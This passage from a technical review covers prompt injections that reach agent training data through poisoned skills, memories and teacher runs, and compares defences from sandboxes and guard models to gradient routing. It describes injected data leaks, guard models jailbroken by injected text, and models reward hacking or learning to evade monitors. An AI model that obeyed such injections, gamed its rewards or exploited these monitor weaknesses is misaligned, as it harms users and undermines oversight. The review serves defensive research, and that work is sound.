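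Ying and colleagues tried reviewing skills before storage and blocking risky actions while the agent worked. On 15 SkillX tasks, the attack triggered once with the review, never with the blocking and twice with both. These numbers are too small to show that combining the defences was worse than using either alone. The review's result is also partly circular, because the review removed skills that a model judged harmful and the test used a similar judgement to count attacks. On Anything2Skill, the attack rate was still 85% with the first blocking rules. It fell to 20% after the researchers added rules based on the attacks that the first ones had missed.

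A defence that learns from experience can also be attacked. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that observed a real attack and then wrote a rule that kept blocking legitimate work. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested defences.

### Saved text compared with weights

Saved text takes hold faster than a trained habit and is easier to inspect:

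| | Saved memory or skill | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bad examples that were enough in experiments | One tool result for a memory; two or three sessions for a skill | About 100 runs in the shop, with direct poisoning |
| When it takes effect | The next session or skill update | After the next round of training and release |
| Who it affects | Anyone whose agent uses that memory or skill | Anyone who uses the model |
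| Inspection | A person can read the text | Testers usually need to know the cue |
| Removal | Delete the entry and everything derived from it, or restore an older version | Retrain the model or return to older weights |

The numbers in the first row measure different things. Two or three sessions were enough to put a harmful step into a skill's text, while the 100 runs made a model act on a trigger almost every time. The number of people affected also varies. A private memory may harm one customer, but a skill that SkillClaw shares could reach every user of the service within one update.

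Being able to read the text is an advantage only if someone reviews it. Automatic systems exist partly so that nobody has to review every lesson, and the SkillJack results suggest that a quick review would miss some harmful skills.

### From a skill into training data

A poisoned skill can also affect a model's weights later, if a developer trains the model on runs in which the agent used that skill. Chen and colleagues list several systems that already combine skills with reinforcement learning or self-training, but they didn't test any of them.

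A poisoned skill could greatly increase the number of poisoned runs because the agent no longer has to visit the attacker's page. Suppose a developer collects 50,000 runs and 10% of them use the skill. If the agent takes the side action in half of those runs, and 45% of them pass the success filter, the training set receives 1,125 poisoned examples. These numbers are invented, but the total is far above the hundred that were enough in the shop. All of these examples could stem from two or three bad sessions. Closed sandboxes wouldn't prevent this if the agent brought the skill with it. And if the developer left the skill's text out of the training records, the student would be trained on the action without its original cue.

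A poisoned skill could also reinforce itself without training. Chen and colleagues warn that agents following one will produce new runs containing the same step, which could look like independent evidence that the step works. They didn't measure this because they stopped after one update. The copies in MemoryDojo show a similar loop in memory, but none of these experiments tested whether a poisoned memory or skill ends up in a model's weights.

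## Where can it be blocked before training?

A developer can block an injected run while the teacher is collecting it, when it is logged, or when runs are filtered for training. But most available defences were built to protect live agents, and few have been tested on training data. Chu's survey found no published defence against attacks that enter through a tool and end up in a model's weights or training data.

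| Stage | Defence | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Closed sandboxes, blocked connections, page cleaning | Apparently no test with poisoned runs |
| Collection | Fewer tools, injection detectors, separate planning, information-flow control | Live agents under attack |
| Logging | Source labels and records of outside effects | Labels on live agents only |
| Filtering | Guard models | Agent runs with obeyed injections |
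| Filtering | Models that judge whole runs | Finished runs without planted injections |
| Filtering | Replay with the user's task hidden | Live agents under attack |
| Filtering | Scores for each step | Answers to maths problems |
| Filtering | Cutting out harmful steps | Agent runs without injections |
| Filtering | Rewriting the data | Chat data with backdoors |

### Keeping injections away from the teacher

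Closed sandboxes of copied websites keep out most injections, though a copied page may already contain one. A few copied websites also offer less variety than thousands of live ones.

Blocking outgoing connections protects the customer's data but may not protect the student. In the lamp run, a firewall would stop the address from reaching the outside server, but the log would still show the teacher trying to send it and then completing the order. A student trained on that run would practise the same request and might later work somewhere with no firewall. The developer therefore has to block these requests and also discard the runs that contain them.

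A permitted channel can also carry data out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where an injected agent can still send private data in a plausible message. Boisvert and colleagues add that an attacker who can't use the network could try to delete data or change permissions instead.

Another option is to give the teacher fewer tools. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo to test a filter in which a model reads the user's task and removes tools the task doesn't seem to need. With GPT-4o, the average attack success rate fell from 16.1% to 2.3%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 80% to 66%. With two other models, the filter removed so many tools that the agents completed only 4% of their tasks. A shopping agent has no obvious need for a tool that sends data to arbitrary addresses, so the filter would probably have prevented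 the leak in the lamp run. The filter can't stop an attack that uses only the tools the task requires.

Before the teacher reads a page, page cleaning removes text that a human visitor couldn't see. This would have deleted the instruction in the lamp run. But it can also remove useful invisible text, such as the labels that describe buttons to screen readers and agents. Cleaning also doesn't remove an injection in a visible job advertisement or, as in the τ-bench experiment, in a tool's output.

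A detector can look for injections in whatever text remains. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a detector that stops the run when it finds one. Under the strongest of four attacks, it cut the attack success rate from 51.0% to 2.5%, with no false alarms on 97 ordinary tasks. They rate it poorly because it also stopped runs in which the agent would have ignored the injection. Agents under attack therefore completed only 11% of their tasks with the detector, compared with 54% without the detector. That is a serious problem for a customer, but a developer collecting data can start another run. However, the attacks used well-known phrasings, and a detector may be more likely to miss an injection that looks like a routine notice.

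### Designs in which web pages can't choose actions

Google DeepMind's CaMeL limits what an injection can do, rather than having to recognise it as detectors do (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). It divides the agent's work between two models. The first sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads outside text but has no tools, and only fills in values that the program needs.

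In the lamp example, the first model might write a program that searches the shop, gets the name and price from each page, picks a lamp under 40 dollars and orders it. The second model reads the page with the hidden instruction, but it can't add a step to the program. It could still return a false price or the wrong product name, and the success filter might catch the error.

Since false values can still do damage, CaMeL also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or blocks the call. For example, a policy could let the agent send the customer's address to the shop but nowhere else.

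These policies check one call at a time, while the program is running. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. One of their rules is

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send message} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted})$$

where **AG** means that the statement must hold at every point on every path the program could take. If a path breaks a rule, the first model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

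Planning in advance is harder for an agent that works through a screen, because it normally has to look at each page before choosing the next click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write out a branch for each situation it expects. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which also labels data by source and permitted readers but is more flexible because the agent can plan as it goes. When a tool returns text that an outsider could have written, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can ask a separate model, which has no tools, about the hidden text. If the planning model has to read the text itself, FIDES treats everything it does afterwards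 as influenced by an outsider, and the policies block consequential actions.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES without its policies let 21 through, and none succeeded when the policies were on. The policies also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but at a much higher cost in completed tasks:

| Tasks completed, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
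|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Share of tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

The zero result depends partly on favourable labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but real developers don't have a list of the attacks they will face. In the τ-bench experiment, the injection came from a tool that looked like part of the company's own system. If the developer had labelled that tool as trusted, the policies would have allowed the leak. FIDES also permits attacks that only change the wording of a reply, such as by adding a product recommendation, and a student model could learn to repeat those changes.

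Because of the lower completion rates, a developer collecting training data would need more attempts to get the same number of successful runs, nearly twice as many in banking. The dataset would also contain fewer tasks in which the agent has to read something and decide what to do next, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file, and the student may need practice at those tasks.

Neither design suits the exploration method behind the WebArena data, because an explorer has no user's task to plan from and chooses each step by what it sees. Their records also contain programs and variable names. A student trained on these records would learn to work that way, so a developer who wants an ordinary step-by-step agent would have to convert them. Nobody appears to have trained a student on runs collected under either system.

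### Logging where each action came from

A developer who keeps an ordinary agent can still use labels like these in the log. The log would record the source of each piece of text and everything the run changed or sent outside the sandbox. For the lamp run, it might look like this:

| Action | Where the details came from | Private data used | Outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a product page | The shop's search results | None | Page request to the shop |
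| Send the address | Hidden text on the product page | Customer's address | Request to an unknown server |
| Order the lamp | Product page and the customer's request | Customer's address | New order in the shop |

A rule that flags every action influenced by a web page would flag the order too, because the product came from the page. The results for the ordinary agent with policies show how damaging such a broad rule can be. A narrower rule would catch the leak and keep the order if it flagged only steps that send private data to a destination that first appeared in outside text.

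The labels have to stay with the data as it is processed. In Nikolaou and colleagues' system, a value made from several sources takes the label of the least trusted one. Without a rule like this, a summary of the product page could enter the log as the agent's own writing, and the server's address would seem to have come from the agent.

The record of outside effects should come from the network and the file system, since the agent's list of actions may be incomplete. For example, the list may show a single command to run a script, while the script contacts several servers. Network traffic revealed the cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba. Keeping such a record requires little beyond storage, but it can't show whether the user wanted the action, and it would miss an injection that changes only the agent's reply.

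### Screening with guard models

Guard models are the only defence here that researchers have tested on training runs in which a teacher obeyed an injection. Boisvert and colleagues ran four of them over the data from their environment-poisoning experiment:

| Guard model | Web: poisoned examples caught | Web: clean examples flagged | τ-bench: poisoned runs caught | τ-bench: clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
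| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

AprielGuard did well on the web data but poorly on the shop data. A customer-service agent routinely handles names, addresses and card numbers, so a tool call containing them looks normal unless the guard model also checks who receives them and what the customer asked for. GPT-OSS-Safeguard made the opposite mistake of reacting to personal details wherever they appeared, and it often flagged a customer's message instead of the tool output that contained the injection.

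Boisvert and colleagues counted a detection only if the guard model flagged the right part of the run. A developer who discards every flagged run would therefore remove more than 20.8% of the poisoned runs, but would also lose about half of the clean ones. If the developer removed only the runs counted in the table, 158 of the 200 poisoned runs would remain, along with about 1,890 of the 3,800 clean ones. The poisoned share would rise from 5% to 7.7%, because a larger proportion of clean runs than poisoned runs would be removed.

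The researchers also suggest that the injected text "effectively jailbreaks" Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, because both caught even less here than in the direct-poisoning data, which contained no instructions. The evidence is thin because both had caught hardly anything in the web data to begin with. Their detection rates there fell from 0.11% and 0.99% to zero. AprielGuard's rate rose from 3.2% to 69.3%, which suggests that an explicit instruction can also make a poisoned example easier to recognise.

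### How much a filter has to catch

If *n* poisoned examples reach a filter and the student can tolerate *T* of them, the filter's recall *r*, the share it catches, has to be at least

$$r \geq 1 - \frac{T}{n}$$

The direct-poisoning experiments give rough values for *T*. 225 web examples were the fewest that produced any successful attacks, and 40 shop runs produced none. A filter would have to catch about 82% of the 1,242 poisoned web examples to leave fewer than 225, and 80% of the 200 shop runs to leave 40. The best guard models caught 69.3% of the web examples and 20.8% of the shop runs.

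Boisvert and colleagues report that 372 poisoned web examples would survive AprielGuard. A recall of 69.3% would leave about 381, so they may have rounded the recall to 70%. Both counts are well above 225.

Combining these guard models wouldn't help much. If AprielGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard made independent mistakes, together they would catch about 71% of the poisoned web examples and 28% of the poisoned shop runs. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the collection, a filter would also need to catch a larger percentage of them as the collection grows. With ten times as many poisoned examples, it would need to catch about 98% in both settings.

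### Judging the whole run

A guard model checks whether a piece of text or an action looks unsafe. For filtering training runs, it is better to check whether each step served the user, which requires the whole run and the original request. Under the instructions for judges in *ATBench* (2026), a run is safe if the agent met an injection and ignored it, and unsafe only if the agent acted unsafely. A filter that followed this rule would keep runs in which the agent ignored an injection, which may help a student model resist later attacks.

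Early judges were poor at identifying unwanted actions. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents and marked those with unnecessary actions that could have side effects. A judge based on GPT-4o mini caught between 32% and 76% of these runs, depending on what it was shown of the final page. But only about 7% of the runs it flagged had the problem, so discarding every flagged run would remove about 13 good runs for each bad one.

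The same study casts doubt on the scorer used in NNetNav, the method that Boisvert and colleagues followed for their web data. Experts found that only 52.5% of the runs it accepted had succeeded, and no other model-based judge exceeded 70%. Judges often accepted the agent's own account of what it had done. This is a particular problem with injections, because a teacher that obeys a fake notice may write in its reasoning that the site requires the step.

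Newer judges are better at recognising success. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found that a simple judge based on Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human labels on 90.9% of 931 phone-agent runs. With GPT-5-mini, the same method used about 3,500 tokens per run, or 175 million tokens for 50,000 runs. Another judge in the comparison also answered a question about side effects, but the researchers scored only its answer about success, so it's unclear how well a current judge would notice the request in the lamp run.

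### Replaying the run

A replay tests what caused an action or whether the task needed it. The simplest version removes one step and continues from there. Without the request to the outside server, the teacher can still order the lamp, so the task didn't need that request.

This test would also flag harmless detours, such as opening a product page that the agent didn't use. It would miss an injection on a page that shows its content only after the agent obeys, because removing the step where the agent obeys makes the task fail. The test needs an environment that the developer can reset, which rules out most live websites. A run with 12 tool calls could need 12 replays, but testing only the steps that send data out would take fewer. No one appears to have published an experiment that tries this on poisoned runs.

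MELON, developed by Zhu and colleagues, instead replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarising the text and following any instructions in it. At each step, it gives the model this neutral request and everything the tools have returned so far. If the model then makes nearly the same tool call as in the original run, the returned text, not the user's request, probably prompted the call. In the lamp example, nothing would prompt the model to order a lamp without the customer's request, but it might still contact the outside server.

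When MELON replays a run with the user's task hidden, the agent may follow the injection earlier than it did in the original run, because it has no other work to finish. MELON therefore saves every tool call from the replay and compares later calls in the original run with all of them.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 80% to 68% and roughly doubled the number of model calls. It raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website, which MELON couldn't distinguish from an attack.

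Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. Of these, 48 worked through the agent's reply, without a tool call, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. In another ten, the original run already had the information the attacker wanted, while the replay made an extra call to fetch it, so the calls didn't match. The remaining eight involved invented information or tools.

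They also describe a version that uses *n* different neutral requests and averages the results. If the average similarity for real attacks is μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of missing an attack is at most

$$\exp\left(-2n(\mu-\theta)^2\right)$$

With 100 requests, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.03%. But it assumes that the tests' errors are independent, and 100 prompts to the same model will probably produce many of the same errors. Each step would also need 100 extra model calls.

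MELON might suit stored runs better than live agents. The replay only has to produce the next call, not carry it out, so a developer could test a saved log without visiting the website again. False alarms would remove some training data instead of interrupting a customer. Under the attack that worked best on each model, MELON stopped about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on GPT-4o and 95% on Llama 3.3 70B. If those rates applied to the poisoned datasets, 23 to 56 of the 1,242 web examples and 4 to 9 of the 200 shop runs would remain. These counts are all below the thresholds, but nobody appears to have tested MELON on training data.

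The log must still contain the injected text, so the developer should run the test before cleaning or shortening it. The replay should use the original teacher, because a more resistant model might ignore an injection that the teacher obeyed. The comparison should focus on where the data went. In the WebArena experiment, the agent sent the user's goal to an outside address, and a replay that doesn't know the goal would send something else to the same address. MELON already compares only the recipient of an email and ignores its contents.

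### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores each step separately, so in principle it could mark the leak as bad even though the order succeeded. Boisvert and colleagues suggest testing this on agents, but so far the evidence comes from mathematics. Ye and colleagues built a filter that averages the step scores of each correct answer and discards the answers with the lowest averages. When it discarded half of the correct answers, it removed 65.9% of those with flawed reasoning.

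Discarding half the data at random would have removed about 50% of the flawed answers, so the scores helped only moderately. By this measure, using the scores to discard half the data would lower the share of flawed answers among the correct ones from 26% to about 18%.

Averaging would work even less well for a long run with one bad action. If 11 steps score 0.9 and the leak scores 0, the average is 0.83, which could easily be higher than the average for a clean but clumsy run. Filtering by the lowest score in a run would avoid this problem but would also make the filter more sensitive to a single scoring mistake. And a model trained to recognise progress towards the goal might give the leak a neutral score, because sending the address neither helps nor prevents the purchase.

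### Removing the step or rewriting the run

A developer who finds a harmful step may want to delete it and keep the rest of the run. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested this with about 1,000 generated runs in which an agent did things like shut down another agent's process. One copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the full runs and another on the same runs without the harmful steps. Dixit then placed each model in a scenario where it could leak confidential information:

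| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Runs with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| Same runs, harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless runs from the same generator | 15.5% |
| Harmless runs from a different generator | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Removing the steps made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that something in the rest of each run carried the tendency, but doesn't identify it. The result comes from one model and one test prompt.

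The generator in this experiment had instructions from the start to produce harmful behaviour, and those instructions could have influenced every step. A teacher that encounters an injection behaves normally until it reads the page, so its earlier steps should be unaffected. Because later steps might refer to the leak or depend on it, discarding the whole run is safer than cutting out one action, and it loses little data if only a few runs contain an injection.

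Developers can rewrite training data without first finding the bad examples. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) have a model rewrite every training example before fine-tuning. For each one, the system looks up similar examples in a collection known to be harmless and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide. Across five backdoor attacks on four small chat models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless examples lowered it to 40.2%. In a timing test, the full method made the whole process take 38.5% longer.

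A rate of 30.7% is still high. Halloran and Bhatt also didn't test agent runs, which are harder to rewrite than chat answers because the actions have to match the results that follow. In the lamp run, a rewriting model given ordinary purchases as a guide might leave out the request to the outside server. But if it kept the server's reply, the record would contain a result with no action before it. Or it might keep the request and reword only the teacher's explanation, and the student would still learn to send the address.

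## Where can it be blocked during and after training?

Some injected runs will get past any filter, and a model in reinforcement learning produces new runs that nobody has filtered. A developer can still monitor those runs during training, change what the model learns from flagged runs, and test the model after training. Most of the evidence on how to handle flagged runs comes from studies of reward hacking, not experiments with injected actions.

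### Five ways to treat a flagged run

Suppose the shopping agent attempts the lamp task eight times under GRPO. It leaks the address in four attempts, two of which succeed, and two of the other four attempts also succeed. A monitor flags all four leaks. The net push on the leak, calculated from the advantages as before, depends on what the developer does next:

| Treatment | Effect on the flagged runs | Net push on the leak |
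|---|---|---|
| None | They earn their usual reward | 0 |
| Dropping | The update ignores them | 0 |
| Masking | The update ignores only the step that sends the address | 0 |
| Zeroing the reward | They count as failures | −2.3 |
| Penalising | They lose one point each | −2.8 |
| Routing | They change only parameters that the developer later deletes | 0 on the rest of the model |

Dropping, masking and routing keep training from reinforcing the leak, which matters if leaking raises the chance of success. But they don't teach the agent to stop leaking. This is a smaller problem in fine-tuning, because a student that has never leaked an address can't learn to do so from a run it never sees.

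Zeroing and penalising work only if at least one attempt in the group doesn't leak. The poisoned shop student leaked data in 99.7% of tasks with the trigger. Even if the trigger appeared throughout training, only about 2.4% of groups of eight attempts would include one without a leak. Penalties should therefore work better while the student is still learning to leak than after it has learned to.

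### Dropping runs with perfect labels

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass by replacing the function that ran the tests. Without intervention, all ten training runs ended in reward hacking. When the researchers dropped every attempt in which the model had cheated, using perfect labels that a real developer wouldn't have, reward hacking still occurred in four of ten runs.

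An attempt was labeled as cheating only if the model replaced the tests and its program was wrong. If the model replaced the tests but its program was right, the attempt stayed in training and earned the full reward. Training therefore kept reinforcing test replacement, which made cheating possible.

The lamp run resembles those correct programs because the agent completed its task but also did something unwanted. A developer could repeat the mistake by flagging a leak only when the address reaches the outside server. Runs in which a firewall blocked the request would then stay in the training data. It is safer to flag every attempt to send the address, whether or not it worked.

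Wong and colleagues later combined dropping with a more sensitive monitor to also catch such attempts. They tested this on medical questions where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Together with easier training questions, this method reduced that behaviour by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. But in an earlier check, the monitor at that setting had also flagged 48% of harmless answers.

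### How large a penalty should be

Penalties can train a model to avoid a behavior, but in the programming experiments, small or rare penalties didn't stop the cheating. Penalties that made up more of the total reward suppressed it more often. The strongest penalty rose with the monitor's suspicion score, up to twice the reward for a correct program. In 40% of the training runs that used it, the model stopped solving problems and returned only wrong answers. Models can also learn to evade a monitor that affects their reward, so its accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work.

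### Zeroed rewards and audits in a large training run

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes zeroing rewards at a much larger scale, in models with up to about a trillion parameters. On most coding tasks, a grading model compares all the attempts in a group, including their code changes and test results. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or downloaded answer, the software counts that attempt as a failure when calculating advantages.

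Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of runs throughout training, but with about 25,000 runs in each training step, that could be up to 500 runs per step. The figure excludes cheating the grader missed, and Xiaomi also closed loopholes in the environments, so we can't tell how much the zeroed rewards contributed. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model, about $330,000 of $2.6 million.

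Some other checks come closer to catching side actions. When the grader ranks successful attempts, it considers whether they avoided unintended effects outside the task, and lower-ranked attempts receive less reward. For office tasks, the checks can also test for changes to unrelated files or databases. An unauthorised refund might fail such a check, but a request that only sends out an address changes no file or database, so the grader would have to notice it in the log.

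The company also audits runs offline during training and uses the results to repair the environments. In the lamp case, the equivalent repair would be to block the planted page so that the agent produces no new examples of obeying it.

Xiaomi masks individual steps, but only for formatting errors and faulty tool calls. The faulty step gets no credit in a successful run and a larger share of the blame than the other steps in a failed one. A developer could treat a leak the same way if the monitor can identify the exact step.

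### Confining the behaviour to removable parameters

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two sets of parameters to a model and leave its original weights unchanged. Ordinary runs train both sets. Runs flagged by a monitor keep their usual reward but train only the second set, which the developer deletes at the end. The second set is meant to absorb the unwanted behaviour, including cases that the monitor missed. Some extra training with the second set switched off helps the model work without it.

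The researchers tested this on the puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, with an eight-billion-parameter model and a monitor that recognised only one way of cheating. When they penalised flagged runs, that kind of cheating disappeared, but the model cheated in other ways in about 26% of runs. With routing, the model cheated in up to 38% of runs before they deleted the second set and in almost none afterwards. Its solve rate on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

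A second test is closer to training on a teacher's runs. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter student on command-line runs that more capable models had produced. Half of the runs contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating runs. Dropping the labelled runs would still leave cheating in 44% of the rest.

They then told the finished students to cheat on 99 new tasks. The student trained with routing never cheated. A student trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks, and one with the extra parameters but no routing cheated on about 80%. The student trained with routing solved about as many tasks honestly as the one trained on perfectly filtered data.

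Without the instruction to cheat, most methods led to cheating on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the results were less clear. The researchers trained only one student per method. They also chose the labelled examples at random, whereas a real monitor tends to miss particular kinds of cheating.

### Do these results apply to injected actions?

Reward hacking and many injected actions differ in how they affect the score. A model cheats because cheating pays, but sending an address away doesn't help it buy a lamp. If a completed task earns 1 point, the expected gain from a side action under a penalty *P* is

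$$\text{gain} = (p_S - p_N) - (r - f)\,P$$

where *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>N</sub> are the success rates with and without the side action, *r* is the monitor's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The penalty discourages the action only if the gain is negative.

Suppose a monitor catches half of the side actions and wrongly flags 5% of other runs. In the amplification experiment by Lai and colleagues, answers from the attacker's server were right about 97% of the time and the model's own answers about 44%. To offset that advantage, the penalty for a flagged run would have to exceed 1.2 points, more than the reward for a correct answer. In *DoomArena*'s shop, GPT-4o succeeded in 43% of runs with a leak and 37% without one, so a penalty of about 0.13 points would be enough.

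The results on reward hacking therefore apply fairly directly to side actions that help the agent succeed, such as obeying a page that withholds its content. They are probably too pessimistic for leaks that don't affect the task, since the agent loses nothing by stopping. But the monitor must still distinguish leaks from ordinary work. AprielGuard caught 9.7% of the poisoned shop runs and flagged 6.5% of the clean ones. Because these rates are so close, the penalty in the GPT-4o example would have to be nearly 2 points.

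The effectiveness of routing is harder to predict. If a monitor caught a fifth of the 200 injected runs in the shop dataset, 40 runs would train only the removable parameters. The other 160 would train both sets of parameters, more than the 100 that were enough to plant a backdoor by direct poisoning. Routing would then depend on the removable parameters absorbing most of what the model learns from those 160 runs, and Ward and colleagues call their evidence for this effect weak.

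Injections are also rarer than loopholes. In the reward-hacking experiments, many or all of the training problems gave the model a chance to cheat, whereas an agent may encounter an injection in one run out of thousands. A developer can make up for this rarity by copying captured injections into a sandbox and training the agent to ignore them.

### Turning injections into counter-examples

A developer who has captured an injection knows exactly what the agent should have ignored. In the lamp run, the developer could use everything up to the product page as the input. The order for the lamp would be the preferred next action, and the request to the outside server would be the rejected one. Training on this pair can work even if the student always leaks the address, because the student doesn't have to find the better action by itself.

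Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained models on similar pairs, but with simulated injections instead of captured ones. They took ordinary requests that came with some data, such as a dish name for which the user wants a recipe, and inserted an unrelated instruction into the data. The preferred response is the recipe, and the rejected response carries out the inserted instruction. For each pair, training minimises

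$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - m_0)\big), \qquad m = \log \frac{p(\text{preferred})}{p(\text{rejected})}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives each response to the input with the injection, so *m* measures how strongly it favours the preferred one. *m*<sub>0</sub> is the original model's value of *m*, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response more strongly than the original model did.

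Before training, the original model writes both responses. It writes the preferred one from a copy of the request without the injection, so it doesn't already have to be able to resist injections. A developer with a captured run could do something similar by deleting the planted text and having the teacher generate its next action.

An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, put almost all injections at the end of the data, and the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When that was the user's own request, it sometimes did nothing. The newer version puts about half of the injections at the start. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

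| Test | Original model | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Tasks completed, AgentDojo | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Tasks completed, web navigation | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |

SecAlign's zero attack success rate on AgentDojo is misleading because its agent does almost nothing, which makes it hard to hijack. Meta-SecAlign's largest loss of usefulness across eight tests was 2.7 points, in web navigation. Its large gain on AgentDojo seems specific to this model, and other models lost one or two points on the same test. The defence is far from complete. When an attacker used the model's weights to optimise the injected text, attacks still succeeded 47.1% of the time on an instruction-following test, down from 98.1% for the original model.

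The student could learn a similar shortcut from captured injections. If they all came from one shop, it might learn to distrust that shop rather than to ignore instructions in web pages. A developer could reduce this risk by placing the same injection on other sites and in other parts of the page.

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, used rewards instead of pairs. Their software builds simulated environments with working tools, finds places where an outsider could write text and plants injections there. The researchers first fine-tuned an agent on successful runs without attacks, then trained it with GRPO under attack, using the reward

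$$R = R_{\text{task}} - R_{\text{injected}}$$

An agent that completes both the user's task and the attacker's scores 0. If it completes the attacker's task but fails the user's, it scores −1. An agent that refuses to do anything also scores 0, so refusing is never the best strategy.

| Attack success | Original model | Fine-tuned on clean successes | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new simulated environments | 25.1% | 29.9% | 22.8% |
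| Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo | 14.2% | 14.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, new simulated environments | 36.1% | 22.5% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, AgentDojo | 29.2% | 27.8% | 18.3% |

Attack success rates fell in every case but remained high. Mou and colleagues report no loss of usefulness. The smaller agent's completion rate in the simulated environments rose from 38% to 71%, although most of that gain came from the clean fine-tuning.

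Neither study started with a student that had already learned an injected action from poisoned runs, so it is unclear whether counter-examples can undo that learning. Counter-examples seem more promising when the cue is an instruction on a page. If the cue is a harmless-looking notice, training the student to ignore instructions may not help, because the notice doesn't contain one.

### Retraining and scanning the finished student

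The simplest repair after training is to fine-tune the student again on clean data. Boisvert and colleagues tested this on backdoored models from their direct-poisoning experiments. They retrained a shop agent, whose original training data was 50% poisoned, on clean airline runs. They also retrained a web agent whose original data was 25% poisoned. The backdoors survived, as the shop backdoor did under clean GRPO, probably because the new training data again lacked the trigger. But these models had seen far more poisoned data than the 2–5% in the environment-poisoning experiment, and a backdoor learned from less poisoned data might be easier to remove.

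A detector called Watch the Weights compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to find behaviours that the training added. In tests, it raised too many false alarms on harmless tasks to be a practical defence. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes how an agent handles every task, so the detector can flag changes in ordinary work as well as the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. Poisoned models tend to memorise some of their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce pieces of its training data. It then tests which pieces change the model's outputs and internal activity in the way a trigger would. A developer can use it without knowing the trigger or the harmful action in advance.

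This approach might work less well on a student that learned from injected runs, because loss masking may leave it unable to reproduce the injection. The student was trained to write the request to the attacker's server, so a scanner might recover that address instead. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

### Reviewing transcripts

A developer can also read what the model did during training, but general reviews may miss a side action. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a guard model, on 409 training runs of Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged 13 runs, none of which contained a call to the attacker's server. They then used a Claude Haiku model as an auditor and repeatedly refined its instructions. With the best instructions, only one of its 22 flags was correct.

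Low precision is hard to avoid when the bad action is rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a leak, and an auditor catches 90% of leaks but wrongly flags 2% of other runs. Only about 4% of the runs it flags will contain a leak. That may be acceptable if people can check every flag, but not if the developer automatically drops or penalises flagged runs.

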